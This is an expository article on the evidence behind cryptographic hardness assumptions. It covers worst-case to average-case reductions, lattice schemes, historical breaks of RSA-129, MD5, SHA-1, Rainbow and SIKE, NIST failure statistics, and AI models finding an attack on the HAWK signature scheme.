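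The proof turns such a reduction into a way of proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment. A satisfying assignment is a short proof that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody has found a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula. Suppose that a verifier, who has limited computing power, consults an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover. The basic protocol comes from Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow:

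1. The verifier runs the reduction, say, a million times with fresh random choices. If each run has ten yes-or-no questions, the verifier sends all ten million to the prover.
2. The prover must support every "yes" with a short proof, and can therefore lie only by answering "no" when the truth is "yes".
3. The verifier knows in advance what fraction of the answers should be "yes", and rejects if there are too few.

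The number of "yes" answers varies by chance by something on the order of 10,000, so the prover can hide only about that many lies. These can spoil about 10,000 of the million runs, so a run picked at random will have honest answers about 99 per cent of the time. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's protocol works when the distribution of the questions doesn't depend on the formula. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the method to non-adaptive reductions where the distribution does depend on the formula.

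Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short interactive proof, given some fixed advice for each formula length, such as the expected fraction of "yes" answers. This would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of complexity classes built on top of NP, to its third level. Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy does not collapse to any level.

Akavia, Goldreich and colleagues removed the need for advice in *On Basing One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness* (2006). They showed that a non-adaptive reduction from an NP-complete problem to inverting any efficiently computable function would imply coNP ⊆ AM. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and AM is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have two-round interactive proofs. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

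Akavia and colleagues also announced a theorem about adaptive reductions, in which later questions may depend on earlier answers. It covered functions for which a prover can convince a verifier how many inputs lead to a given output. Multiplication is one of them, because anyone who has a number's prime factors can count the ways to write it as a product of two numbers. In 2010 Akavia and colleagues found a gap in their proof and withdrew the claim. Bogdanov and Brzuska later proved it by another method in *On Basing Size-Verifiable One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness* (2014). Therefore, unless coNP ⊆ AM, no such reduction can derive the hardness of factoring from that of an NP-complete problem.

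Despite these results, one-way functions may still exist, and P ≠ NP may still imply them. The theorems don't rule out adaptive reductions to functions whose inputs can't be counted in this way. They also apply only to reductions that work with every possible inverting device, including one with unlimited computing power, so a proof that used the attacker's limits could avoid them.

### Turning any instance into a random one

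For some problems outside the NP-complete class, a solver that works on a small fraction of instances can be used to solve all of them. The standard example is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x given y = g^x modulo p. Here p is a fixed prime and g is a fixed number whose powers give every non-zero remainder modulo p.

Suppose Eve has a program that solves 1 per cent of instances, and she wants to solve one that it can't. She picks a random r and computes y·g^r, which equals g^(x+r). Since r is random, this is a uniformly random instance, however unusual y was. Eve runs the program on it and subtracts r from the answer, modulo p − 1. If the program answered correctly, the result is x, which she can check by raising g to that power, which should give y.

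For example, with p = 23, g = 5 and y = 8, Eve might pick r = 9. Since 5^9 leaves remainder 11 when divided by 23, she submits 8 × 11 = 88, which leaves remainder 19. The program returns 15, so x is 15 − 9 = 6, and 5^6 leaves remainder 8, as required.

Each try succeeds with probability 1 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that 459 tries all fail is 0.99^459, or just under 1 per cent, so Eve solves any instance with 99 per cent probability. For a given p and g, then, either some efficient algorithm solves every discrete logarithm with high probability, or every efficient algorithm fails on almost all of them. Researchers call this property random self-reducibility.

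Random self-reducibility doesn't show that any instance is hard. It also relates only instances that share the same prime, and some primes are much weaker than others, such as those for which p − 1 has only small factors. RSA has the same property for a fixed public key, but nobody knows how to turn an arbitrary large number into a random one whose factors would reveal those of the original.

An NP-complete problem is unlikely to have this property. Eve can choose all 459 values of r in advance, so her method is non-adaptive and uses the same distribution of questions for every y. Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed that no such method exists for an NP-complete problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

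### From the worst lattice to a random one

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found a more far-reaching connection using lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, made of all whole-number combinations of n basis vectors. The shortest vector problem is to find the non-zero point nearest the origin. This is hard when the basis vectors are long and point in nearly the same direction.

Ajtai's random problem resembles a knapsack, but it is not an easy problem in disguise, as Merkle and Hellman's broken knapsack was. Each weight is a column of n random numbers modulo q. The task is to add and subtract some of the columns so that every row of the result is zero modulo q. Ajtai proved that anyone who can do this efficiently for a noticeable fraction of random lists of columns can also approximate the shortest vector in every n-dimensional lattice to within a factor polynomial in n. So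 if approximating the shortest vector that closely is hard for even one family of lattices, almost all the random lists are hard.

The reduction starts with a set of long vectors from the lattice. It uses them to generate lattice points and adds enough random noise to make their positions look uniform. The solver then finds a small combination of these positions that cancels out, and the same combination of the nearby lattice points gives a new, shorter lattice vector. The reduction repeats this with the shorter vectors until it can make no more progress. As Bogdanov and Trevisan point out, the reduction is adaptive because each round depends on the answers from the one before, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.

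Ajtai's problem gives one-way functions, and other lattice problems give public-key encryption. The most widely used of these is learning with errors, or LWE, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The secret s is a list of n numbers modulo q, and the attacker sees many linear equations about it that are all slightly wrong. Suppose s is (3, 5) and q is 17. Then 4s₁ + 7s₂ is 47, or 13 modulo 17, but the attacker might see 14. Similarly, 10s₁ + 2s₂ is 6 modulo 17, but the attacker might see 5. If the equations were exact, the attacker could use school algebra to recover s from about n of them. But each step of the algebra combines the errors from several equations, and the errors soon grow too large for this method to work.

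Bob can publish a long list of such equations as his public key. To send a bit, Alice adds up a random selection of them and, if the bit is 1, adds about q/2 to the total. Bob knows s, so he can subtract the correct total. The bit is 0 if the remainder is near 0 and 1 if it is near q/2.

Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector's length in every n-dimensional lattice. The approximation factor is about n/α, ignoring logarithms, where α measures the size of the errors relative to q. The reduction starts with widely scattered random lattice points, which are easy to generate, and repeatedly uses the LWE solver and a quantum computation to produce points closer to the origin. The errors must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.8√n, so that each round at least halves the points' spread. Later versions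 of the reduction need no quantum computer, under different conditions on n and q.

Lattice cryptography therefore has a proof, which factoring lacks, that random instances are as hard as the worst instances of a related problem. But that related problem is probably not NP-hard. Finding the exact shortest vector in a lattice is NP-hard under randomized reductions, while an algorithm by László Lovász, also used to break knapsack ciphers, efficiently finds a vector within a factor of 2^((n−1)/2) of the shortest in n dimensions. Cryptography relies on the hardness of problems between these two, which ask for approximations within a polynomial factor. At the factors in Ajtai's and Regev's theorems, both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs, and if such a problem were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP.

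The reductions are also very loose at real key sizes. A reduction that multiplies the attacker's work by n^10 is still polynomial, but for n = 1,024 the factor is 2^100. An attack on LWE that took 2^128 steps would then give a lattice algorithm with 2^228 steps, which might be slower than existing algorithms. In that case, the theorem would not rule out the attack, even if lattice problems are as hard as people believe.

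Practical schemes don't always meet the theorem's conditions either. ML-KEM is the US standard for establishing shared keys, and it is meant to resist quantum computers. Its middle version works in dimension 768. At that dimension, Regev's theorem requires errors with a standard deviation of about 22, but ML-KEM's are never larger than 2. The theorem supports the general design, but the designers chose the key size by estimating how much computation the best attacks would take, as designers do for schemes based on factoring.

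ML-KEM also uses structured lattices, in which a short list of numbers determines a large block of the coefficient matrix. An unstructured 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 independent entries, while ML-KEM's matrix depends on only 2,304. This makes the scheme faster, but the corresponding reductions start from lattices with the same kind of symmetry. If that symmetry makes problems on even the worst such lattices easy, as attacks found in 2026 suggest for some structured problems, the reductions provide no assurance.

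### Narrowing the gap between the worlds

In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass looked for a natural problem that is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist, rather than trying to derive one-way functions from worst-case hardness. The problem they found is computing a string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a set time, such as n² steps for a string of n bits. For example, a very short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but a million random bits almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself.

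To see how hardness here gives a one-way function, let f take a number ℓ and a program of length ℓ, run the program for the allowed time, and output ℓ together with whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert f could find the shortest program for a string x by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. An inverter that rarely fails on outputs of f also rarely fails on random strings. This is because every n-bit string has a program that contains the string and is only slightly longer than n bits, so its shortest program is at most that long. The function f is therefore at most polynomially less likely to produce the string than a uniform random draw is.

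The proof of the converse uses pseudorandom generators, whose outputs look random even though short programs can produce them. Liu and Pass had to design a generator whose outputs make up a large enough fraction of all strings. Otherwise, an algorithm could be right on most strings and still be wrong on every output of the generator.

Their theorem separates Minicrypt and Cryptomania from the other three worlds, but doesn't show which group our world belongs to. According to Quanta Magazine, Pessiland would be ruled out if somebody proved that an algorithm that solves this one problem on average would make every NP problem easy on average. A proof that it would make every NP problem easy in all cases would rule out Heuristica too, and P ≠ NP would then be essentially enough for cryptography.

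Another way to get from worst-case to average-case hardness uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs without changing what they do. If two programs of equal length always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. Let f take random bits and use them to scramble a program Z that always outputs 0. If f is not one-way, Eve can use an inverter for f to decide whether any given formula φ has a satisfying assignment. She treats φ as a program that outputs 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 otherwise, pads it to the length of Z, and scrambles it. She then runs the inverter on the result to look for random bits that would have produced it from Z.

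If φ has no satisfying assignment, it behaves exactly like Z, so the inverter should succeed about as often as it does on Z. If φ has a satisfying assignment, no random bits can turn Z into a program that behaves like φ, so the inverter must fail. Eve can check the inverter's answer by scrambling Z herself. This test works for every φ, so worst-case hardness is enough to make f one-way.

This argument is consistent with the theorem of Akavia and colleagues, even though Eve can put her questions to the inverter non-adaptively, because their theorem concerns reductions that work with any inverter and this argument requires an efficient one. An inverter with unlimited computing power could detect that Eve had scrambled φ instead of Z, and return no answer.

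*Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity* strengthened this approach in 2025. The earlier argument could show only that SAT was as hard on average as the obfuscation was to break. Ilango and Lombardi, who wrote the paper, point out that this seems circular, because every known construction of obfuscation already assumes that some NP problems are equally hard on average. Their theorem also assumes obfuscation, secure against attacks of up to a certain exponential size, but its conclusion is stronger. If finding an n-bit input that makes a circuit output 1 takes nearly 2^n steps in the worst case, there are families of one-way functions for which no attack is much better than guessing. An attacker who runs for T steps succeeds with probability at most T/2^n times a polynomial in n.

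That worst-case assumption is much stronger than P ≠ NP. AI systems refuted the strong Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026, but this didn't refute Ilango and Lombardi's assumption, because the hypothesis concerns formulas made of short conditions, while their assumption allows any circuit of polynomial size.

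## How often have hardness assumptions failed?

Since the 1970s, cryptographers have abandoned many problems they once assumed were hard. Some attacks improved gradually, and users could compensate by using longer keys. Others recovered a secret key in an hour on an old computer, and the schemes they broke were not worth repairing.

### Slow erosion

In August 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced the public to RSA, a new cipher by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. The inventors offered $100 to the first person to read a message encrypted with a 129-digit public number, later called RSA-129. Reading it required finding the number's two prime factors. Gardner printed Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years.

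Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland solved the problem in April 1994 by organising about 600 volunteers, whose roughly 1,600 computers worked on it for eight months. The decrypted message read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981. It searches for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored. For example, if N = 1649, the square of 41 leaves remainder 32, and the square of 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves remainder 114, the squares of 114 and 80 leave the same remainder, so N divides (114 − 80)(114 + 80), which is 34 × 194. N shares the factor 17 with 34, which gives 1649 = 17 × 97. Remainders with only small prime factors are the easiest to combine into a square,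 and each volunteer's computer could search for them independently.

Rivest's estimate was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. The inventors' paper, published early in 1978, included a faster method by Richard Schroeppel, which needs roughly e^√(ln N · ln ln N) steps. For RSA-129 this is about 6 × 10^17 steps, or 20,000 years at a million steps a second. The 1994 computation took the equivalent of about 5,000 years at that speed, so the formula's estimate was only about four times too high. But the formula estimates only the total work, which hundreds of people could share on much faster machines.

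Factoring methods kept improving. In 2020 a team used the number field sieve to factor a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A typical RSA key now has 617 digits, and factoring it would take about 200 billion times as much work, according to the standard formula for that method. Longer keys have therefore protected RSA against ordinary computers, but they don't protect old messages, which an eavesdropper could have recorded in 1977 and decrypted in 1994.

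### An asymptotic collapse

Longer keys help much less when an attack changes how difficulty grows with key length. This happened in 2013 to the discrete logarithm problem in finite fields of small characteristic. The usual form of the problem uses numbers modulo a large prime, while the elements of these fields are polynomials with coefficients modulo 2 or 3. Such fields suit computer hardware, and some elliptic-curve schemes relied on them.

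Attackers look for polynomials that split into factors of low degree, much as the quadratic sieve looks for numbers with small prime factors. Each such polynomial gives an equation relating the logarithms of its factors, and with enough equations attackers can solve for the logarithms using linear algebra. Until 2012, most of the work was finding these polynomials by trial and error.

Antoine Joux, and separately a team in Dublin, then found ways to generate them. In a field with q elements, x^q − x is the product of x − a over every element a. For example, modulo 3, x³ − x = x(x − 1)(x − 2). Substituting other expressions for x gives an attacker a huge family of polynomials that are certain to split, without any search. By June 2013 Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Emmanuel Thomé had a method that takes about n^(O(log n)) steps for an n-bit field. They didn't prove the running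 time, but computations soon confirmed the threat, with the record rising from 1,778 bits in February 2013 to 9,234 bits in January 2014.

Such an attack is called quasi-polynomial, because its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. If one took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps on an n-bit key, doubling the key from 4,096 to 8,192 bits would raise the number of steps from 2^144 to 2^169. Doubling the key length squares the number of steps for an attacker who has to try every key.

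Security estimates for particular systems fell just as quickly. In a 2013 analysis, the new algorithms reduced one curve, which designers had rated at 128 bits of security, to about 95 bits, but had no effect on a second curve. In 2014 Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel broke the first curve with about six core-years of computing and lowered the estimate for the second to 59 bits. The discrete logarithm problem modulo a large prime was unaffected, because ordinary integers have no counterpart to the identity for x^q − x.

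### Two sudden breaks

Rainbow and SIKE were candidates in a competition that NIST opened in 2016 to find public-key schemes that quantum computers can't break. Researchers broke both schemes in 2022, after years of public review.

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, had reached the final round. Its public key is a list of quadratic equations in many variables, and a signature is a solution to them. The signer knows a secret change of variables that splits the variables into "oil" and "vinegar" so that no equation multiplies two oil variables together. Once the signer picks random values for the vinegar variables, the equations are linear in the oil variables and easy to solve. Jacques Patarin had introduced this idea in 1997, and Rainbow used two layers of it to make keys and signatures smaller.

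In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM Research found an attack that exploits the scheme's layers. For the smallest parameters, the attacker picks a random vector. With probability about 1/16, this vector leads to a small space containing part of the secret key, and the attacker can then find that part by solving a much smaller system of equations. On an ordinary laptop, the attack took 53 hours on average to recover the secret key for the smallest parameter set from the competition's second round.

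SIKE relied on a problem that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed for cryptography in 2011. Each party's secret is a path through a vast network of elliptic curves linked by maps called isogenies. The two ends of the path are public. To let both parties arrive at the same shared key, each also publishes where their secret path sends certain points. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven showed in July 2022 that an attacker can use those points to find the path.

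Castryck and Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 about pairs of elliptic curves. The attacker guesses the next part of Bob's secret path and uses the published points to construct a new geometric object. If the guess is right, the object splits into two elliptic curves, and otherwise it almost certainly doesn't. In SIKEp434, the smallest parameter set in the competition, Bob's path has 137 steps with about three choices at each. Trying whole paths would take around 3^137 attempts, but an attacker who can check each step needs only a few hundred. Their program recovered the key in about an hour on one core of a server processor from 2013. The largest parameter set took less than a day, so longer keys wouldn't have made the scheme secure. NIST had advanced SIKE to a further round of study less than four weeks before the attack.

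Neither attack broke the older problem on which its target was based. Beullens's attack doesn't break Patarin's original design with suitable parameters, and Castryck and Decru's method doesn't find a path without the extra points.

### Hash functions with no reduction

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, and nobody ever derived their security from a separate mathematical problem. Rivest designed MD5 in 1991, and the US National Security Agency designed SHA-1, published in 1995. Both scramble their input through dozens of steps of simple bit operations. Users assumed that brute force was the fastest way to find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. For MD5's 128-bit fingerprints, brute force takes about 2^64 tries, because 2^64 files form about 2^127 pairs.

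Hans Dobbertin found a collision in a central component of MD5 in 1996. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for the complete function, each found in about an hour on an IBM server. Wang's team started with pairs of messages that differed in a few bits and chose the other bits so that the differences cancelled out by the last step.

Their colliding messages were meaningless, so the danger wasn't obvious to everyone. But a digital signature normally covers only a file's fingerprint, so two files that collide can share a signature. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger showed how to take any two files and add data to each until their MD5 fingerprints matched. The next year they and others used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to make two colliding web certificates. A commercial authority signed the harmless one, and its signature was also valid for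 the other, which let the researchers vouch for any website.

In 2012 investigators discovered that the spy malware Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a Microsoft update. The first MD5 collisions had been published eight years earlier. In *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein cites Flame as a reminder that a difficult and expensive attack is still a disaster for everyone who relies on the broken key.

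SHA-1 followed the same course more slowly. Wang and colleagues announced a theoretical attack in 2005, and in 2017 Stevens and colleagues at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The attack took about 2^63 evaluations of SHA-1, against 2^80 for brute force. When developers of the WebKit browser engine added the two files to their code archive as a test, the archive software stopped working properly because it relied on SHA-1 to tell files apart. By 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin could make any two chosen files collide.

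The attacks that broke MD5 and SHA-1 find two files with the same fingerprint. Finding a file that matches a fingerprint somebody else has chosen is much harder, and a 2009 attack that does this for MD5 needs about 2^123 steps.

### A change of computer

All of these attacks run on ordinary computers. In 1994, the year RSA-129 was factored, Peter Shor of Bell Labs showed that a quantum computer could factor integers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time.

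The algorithm factors N by finding how many steps a sequence of remainders takes to repeat. For N = 1649, the remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on after division by N repeat every 48 steps, because 2^48 leaves remainder 1. Halfway through the cycle, 2^24 leaves remainder 290, so 290² also leaves remainder 1, and N divides 290² − 1 = 289 × 291. As in the quadratic sieve, common factors then split N, since 289 shares the factor 17 with N and 291 shares 97. For a 617-digit number, the cycle is far too long to follow step by step. A quantum computer can process all the exponents in superposition and then apply a Fourier transform, which makes a measurement likely to reveal the cycle's length.

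Shor's result showed that the definition of an efficient adversary had depended on an assumption about physics. It did not change the evidence about ordinary computers. Nobody in 1994 had a machine that could run the algorithm on a real key, but the estimated size of the machine required has since fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would take 20 million imperfect quantum bits running for eight hours. Gidney's 2025 estimate was fewer than a million running for less than a week.

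Quantum computers weaken other schemes much less. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm, the standard quantum method for searching through keys, reduces 2^128 tries to about 2^64 quantum steps, which are hard to divide among machines. Users of AES, the standard shared-key cipher, can compensate by switching from 128-bit to 256-bit keys. RSA users would need impractically long keys, which is why NIST looked for replacements.

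### Two false alarms about lattices

The most important replacements rely on lattices, and twice in recent years a researcher has announced a quantum algorithm that would have undermined them. Both claims tried to extend Shor's algorithm, which exploits cyclic symmetry, like that of a polygon that can only rotate. Adding flips gives the dihedral group. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, calls it strange that this one addition seems to take away the quantum computer's power. Regev showed in 2004 that an efficient quantum solution to the dihedral coset problem, which is based on this group, would also solve approximate shortest-vector problems in lattices. The best known method for the dihedral problem, which Greg Kuperberg found in 2005, takes 2^(O(√n)) steps.

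In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems that used a variant of the dihedral puzzle. Ivezic (2026) recounts in *Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM's Foundation a New Quantum Target* that Thomas Vidick and Hongxun Wu independently found a flaw, and Chen withdrew the claim within days. The error was in the ninth step, and Chen didn't know how to fix it. The claim's approximation factor was too large to threaten basic lattice encryption directly, but Peikert thinks other researchers would probably have extended a working method to smaller factors.

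In *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms*, Zhang (2025) proposed a replacement for the faulty step. In *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing*, Apon (2025) replied that the new algorithm was based on basic misunderstandings of quantum mechanics.

The second alarm was a preliminary draft dated 31 July by Daniel Simon (2026), whose quantum algorithm of the early 1990s had inspired Shor's. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* claimed to solve the problem itself. Each sample can be turned into a readable random label k and a quantum bit whose phase is ks/N of a full turn, where s is the secret. Regev had shown how to combine many such bits to learn about s, provided the solver could erase some leftover information. Erasing it seemed to require solving random knapsack-like problems, which nobody could do efficiently. Simon proposed to sort the bits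 into groups and erase the information another way.

Specialists checking the proof together online had confirmed gaps in two of its lemmas by 9 August, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026). Simon revised the draft on 11 August, and Daniel Apon answered that night with a one-page counterexample to the repaired lemma. The counterexample did not settle whether the algorithm might work for some other reason.

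Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) settled the question for that version on 15 August in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*. They proved that the algorithm behaves almost identically when given only the leading third of each label's digits. But the phase depends on the whole label. If N is 1,000 and s is 637, for example, an error of 1 in the label k moves the phase by 637 thousandths of a turn. An algorithm that ignores so much of each label can guess the last bit of s only negligibly better than chance. Gupte and colleagues released a version of the proof that the Lean software can check. Bernstein (2026) summarised the result as a lower bound of 2^(n/9) on the amount of computation the algorithm needs divided by its probability of success.

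Simon at first said only that the refutation was under evaluation. On 7 October he replied to it in a note added to the paper, and he posted another revision the next day. Ivezic reported on 11 October that Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn their result. Their theorem covers the August algorithm and a wider class of algorithms that discard the same information. It doesn't rule out every method built on Regev's approach, but they conclude that a successful one would probably have to make much more use of the labels.

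Neither episode counts as a failure of a lattice assumption. But nobody has proved that quantum computers can't solve these problems, so reviewers had to find the specific mistake in each claim before they could dismiss it.

### Counting the failures

Famous cases don't give a failure rate, because people rarely write about the schemes that survived. A better sample is the 69 submissions that NIST accepted in 2017 for the first round of its competition. Bernstein followed them up in *Quantifying Risks in Cryptographic Selection Processes* (2023), counting a submission as broken if its smallest proposed parameters turned out to be easier to break than AES-128, the minimum NIST had asked for.

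| Group | Submissions | Broken by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Those still unbroken when the first round ended | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Those that NIST took into the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

The definition is strict enough to include not only complete collapses such as SIKE's, but also schemes that fell somewhat short of their target and might recover with larger keys. A broken scheme also doesn't always mean a false hardness assumption. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes eight published constructions that failed even though their underlying assumptions stood. However, the count includes only published attacks, so the true share of weak submissions may be higher.

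Expert selection didn't obviously help. The submissions that NIST promoted had a higher failure rate than the whole group that was unbroken at the end of the first round. This may be because attackers concentrated on the schemes still under consideration and missed weaknesses in the others. The numbers are also small enough that three fewer breaks would have lowered the promoted group's failure rate to 25 per cent.

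Time under public attack made a clearer difference. About 30 per cent of the submissions failed during the first round, which lasted just over a year. The survivors then failed at an average of roughly 6 or 7 per cent a year. These figures don't directly compare new ideas with old ones, since some of the submissions already had decades of research behind them.

The oldest of these was Classic McEliece, based on a cipher Robert McEliece published in 1978. Its public key describes an error-correcting code. The sender encrypts a message by adding deliberate errors, and only the key's owner knows the structure that makes them easy to correct. Bernstein's blog cr.yp.to (2025) estimated that breaking the smallest version would take 2^157 bit operations with ideas from the 1980s and 2^151 with the best attacks of 2025. The estimated security of lattice schemes had fallen further. A 2010 paper estimated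 that breaking lattices of dimension 256 would take 2^150 operations, while recent NIST estimates for dimension 512 were in a similar range, 2^135 to 2^158. Bernstein is a member of the Classic McEliece team, but the comparison uses published estimates.

In August 2026, 48 years after McEliece was proposed, researchers announced a quasi-polynomial attack on it. Peikert explains that the attack begins with a method for telling a public key from random data, which takes around 2^115 operations for real parameters. The attacker can then attach a ciphertext to the key and run a similar test to find the errors, one position at a time. This second part relies on some unproven steps and takes more computation, so the attack isn't a practical break. Asymptotically, though, it weakens McEliece in the same way that earlier attacks weakened small-characteristic discrete logarithms.

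Peikert suggests that earlier research was too narrow. Most attackers had treated the public key as a random code and looked for faster ways to correct errors in random codes. The new attack uses algebraic geometry, and its discoverers found it while trying to build a system for private database searches. In the formula for failed searches given earlier, this means that those decades of work had a lower chance of finding a fast attack than their number suggested. The variety of mathematics people have tried on a problem may matter as much as how long they have tried.

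### What went with survival

Several of the broken schemes had extra structure, added for speed, smaller keys or some new function. Merkle and Hellman's knapsack had a disguised easy list, Rainbow had a second layer, and SIKE had published points. Peikert says that researchers broke virtually all the McEliece variants that used other codes to shrink the keys, but not the original. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reaches a related conclusion about lattices. It finds that a new quantum attack is an asymptotic improvement against structured lattices but not against unstructured ones.

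Structure alone doesn't reliably predict failure. Every public-key scheme needs some structure, because the owner of the secret key must be able to do something that others can't. RSA has a great deal of it and has lasted for decades against ordinary computers. The lack of a reduction doesn't reliably predict failure either. AES, like MD5, has no reduction behind it, but it was chosen from 15 designs in an open competition, and a 2011 attack on full AES-128 was only about four times faster than trying every key.

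A scheme's clean record is also weaker evidence of security if the scheme was chosen because it survived. Suppose 100 schemes each have a 10 per cent chance of failing every year. After 20 years about 12 will be left, but each will still have a 10 per cent chance of failing the next year.

Survival is better evidence of a scheme's security if the schemes differed in quality from the start. Suppose that half of the 100 schemes fail at 30 per cent a year and the other half at 1 per cent. After ten years, about 45 of the stronger schemes and only one or two of the weaker ones remain, so a randomly chosen survivor has about a 2 per cent chance of failing in the next year. The falling rate among the NIST submissions looks more like this second case, although McEliece shows that a weakness can stay hidden for much longer than ten years.

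The public record also leaves out secret attacks. IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, while working on the US encryption standard DES in the mid-1970s. They kept it secret at the National Security Agency's request, and academic researchers rediscovered it more than a decade later.

The 48 per cent figure doesn't apply to AES, factoring or plain lattices. AES doesn't need the hidden structure of a public-key scheme and has faced intense public attack since 1998. Factoring has a much longer history, but attacks on it have improved repeatedly, and there is a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for it. Plain lattices have resisted quantum attacks so far, and worst-case reductions support their general design, but the dimension needed for a given level of security has risen. Averaging these three with the 69 submissions would overstate the risk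 for AES and understate it for a scheme proposed last year. For a new assumption that few people have tried to break, the best available starting point is the record of the NIST submissions in their first few years, when nearly half failed.

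## Do the assumptions hold when the attacker is an AI system?

A hardness assumption covers every efficient algorithm, so if it is true, neither a person nor an AI system can break it. But the evidence for such assumptions is mostly that skilled people have tried to break them and failed, and AI systems are now trying too. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that within a year language models had gone from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed.

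### HAWK

One of those flaws was in HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme whose designers include Leo Ducas of Leiden University. HAWK was a candidate in a later NIST competition for signature schemes that resist quantum computers. It had passed two rounds of review, and NIST advanced it to the third in May 2026.

HAWK hides the simplest lattice, the set of points whose coordinates are whole numbers. In two dimensions the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate this lattice, but so do (2, 1) and (3, 2). The owner keeps the second pair secret and publishes only the dot products of its vectors with themselves and each other, which are 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, 2×3 + 1×2 = 8 and 3×3 + 2×2 = 13. To forge signatures, Eve has to work back from these three numbers to vectors as short as (1, 0). This means finding whole numbers a and b for which 5a² + 16ab + 13b² = 1. One solution is a = 2 and b = −1, because 2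 × (2, 1) − (3, 2) = (1, 0). Eve could find it by trial and error in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, has 1,024.

HAWK's lattice has extra symmetry, which makes the scheme more efficient. The symmetry comes from a number system built around ζ, a complex number that equals 1 when raised to a certain power of two. In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved that an attacker who found one more symmetry of the right kind could search for short vectors in about half as many dimensions. They knew of no such symmetry in HAWK. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one, which comes from replacing ζ with −ζ. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) proved that an attacker can recover the key by solving shortest-vector problems in dimension n/2 + 1, which is 257 for HAWK-512.

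Anthropic described this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, but the attack reduces the work by far more than a factor of two. According to The Hacker News (2026), the HAWK team confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size, the number of dimensions an attacker has to handle at once. The reduction in work is much larger because the work grows exponentially with the block size. Straznickas and Weis estimate that recovering a HAWK-512 key takes 2^108 operations instead of 2^150, a reduction by a factor of about 4 trillion. For HAWK-1024, the number falls from 2^288 to 2^182. These exponents fall by only 28 and 37 per cent. They come close to halving under the less rigorous method that HAWK's designers used for their own estimates, which gives about 2^81 and 2^147, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

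Both versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK-512 is now easier to break than AES-128, so it counts as broken by Bernstein's definition. Anthropic also ran the full attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge. The released program should take about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. It signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with NIST's reference software.

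Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but not in lattices, and mostly advised on project management. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling the parameters would have restored its security but made it too inefficient to compete. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Hengyi Luo also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a weaker attack by a different method,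 reported in a preprint dated 17 July.

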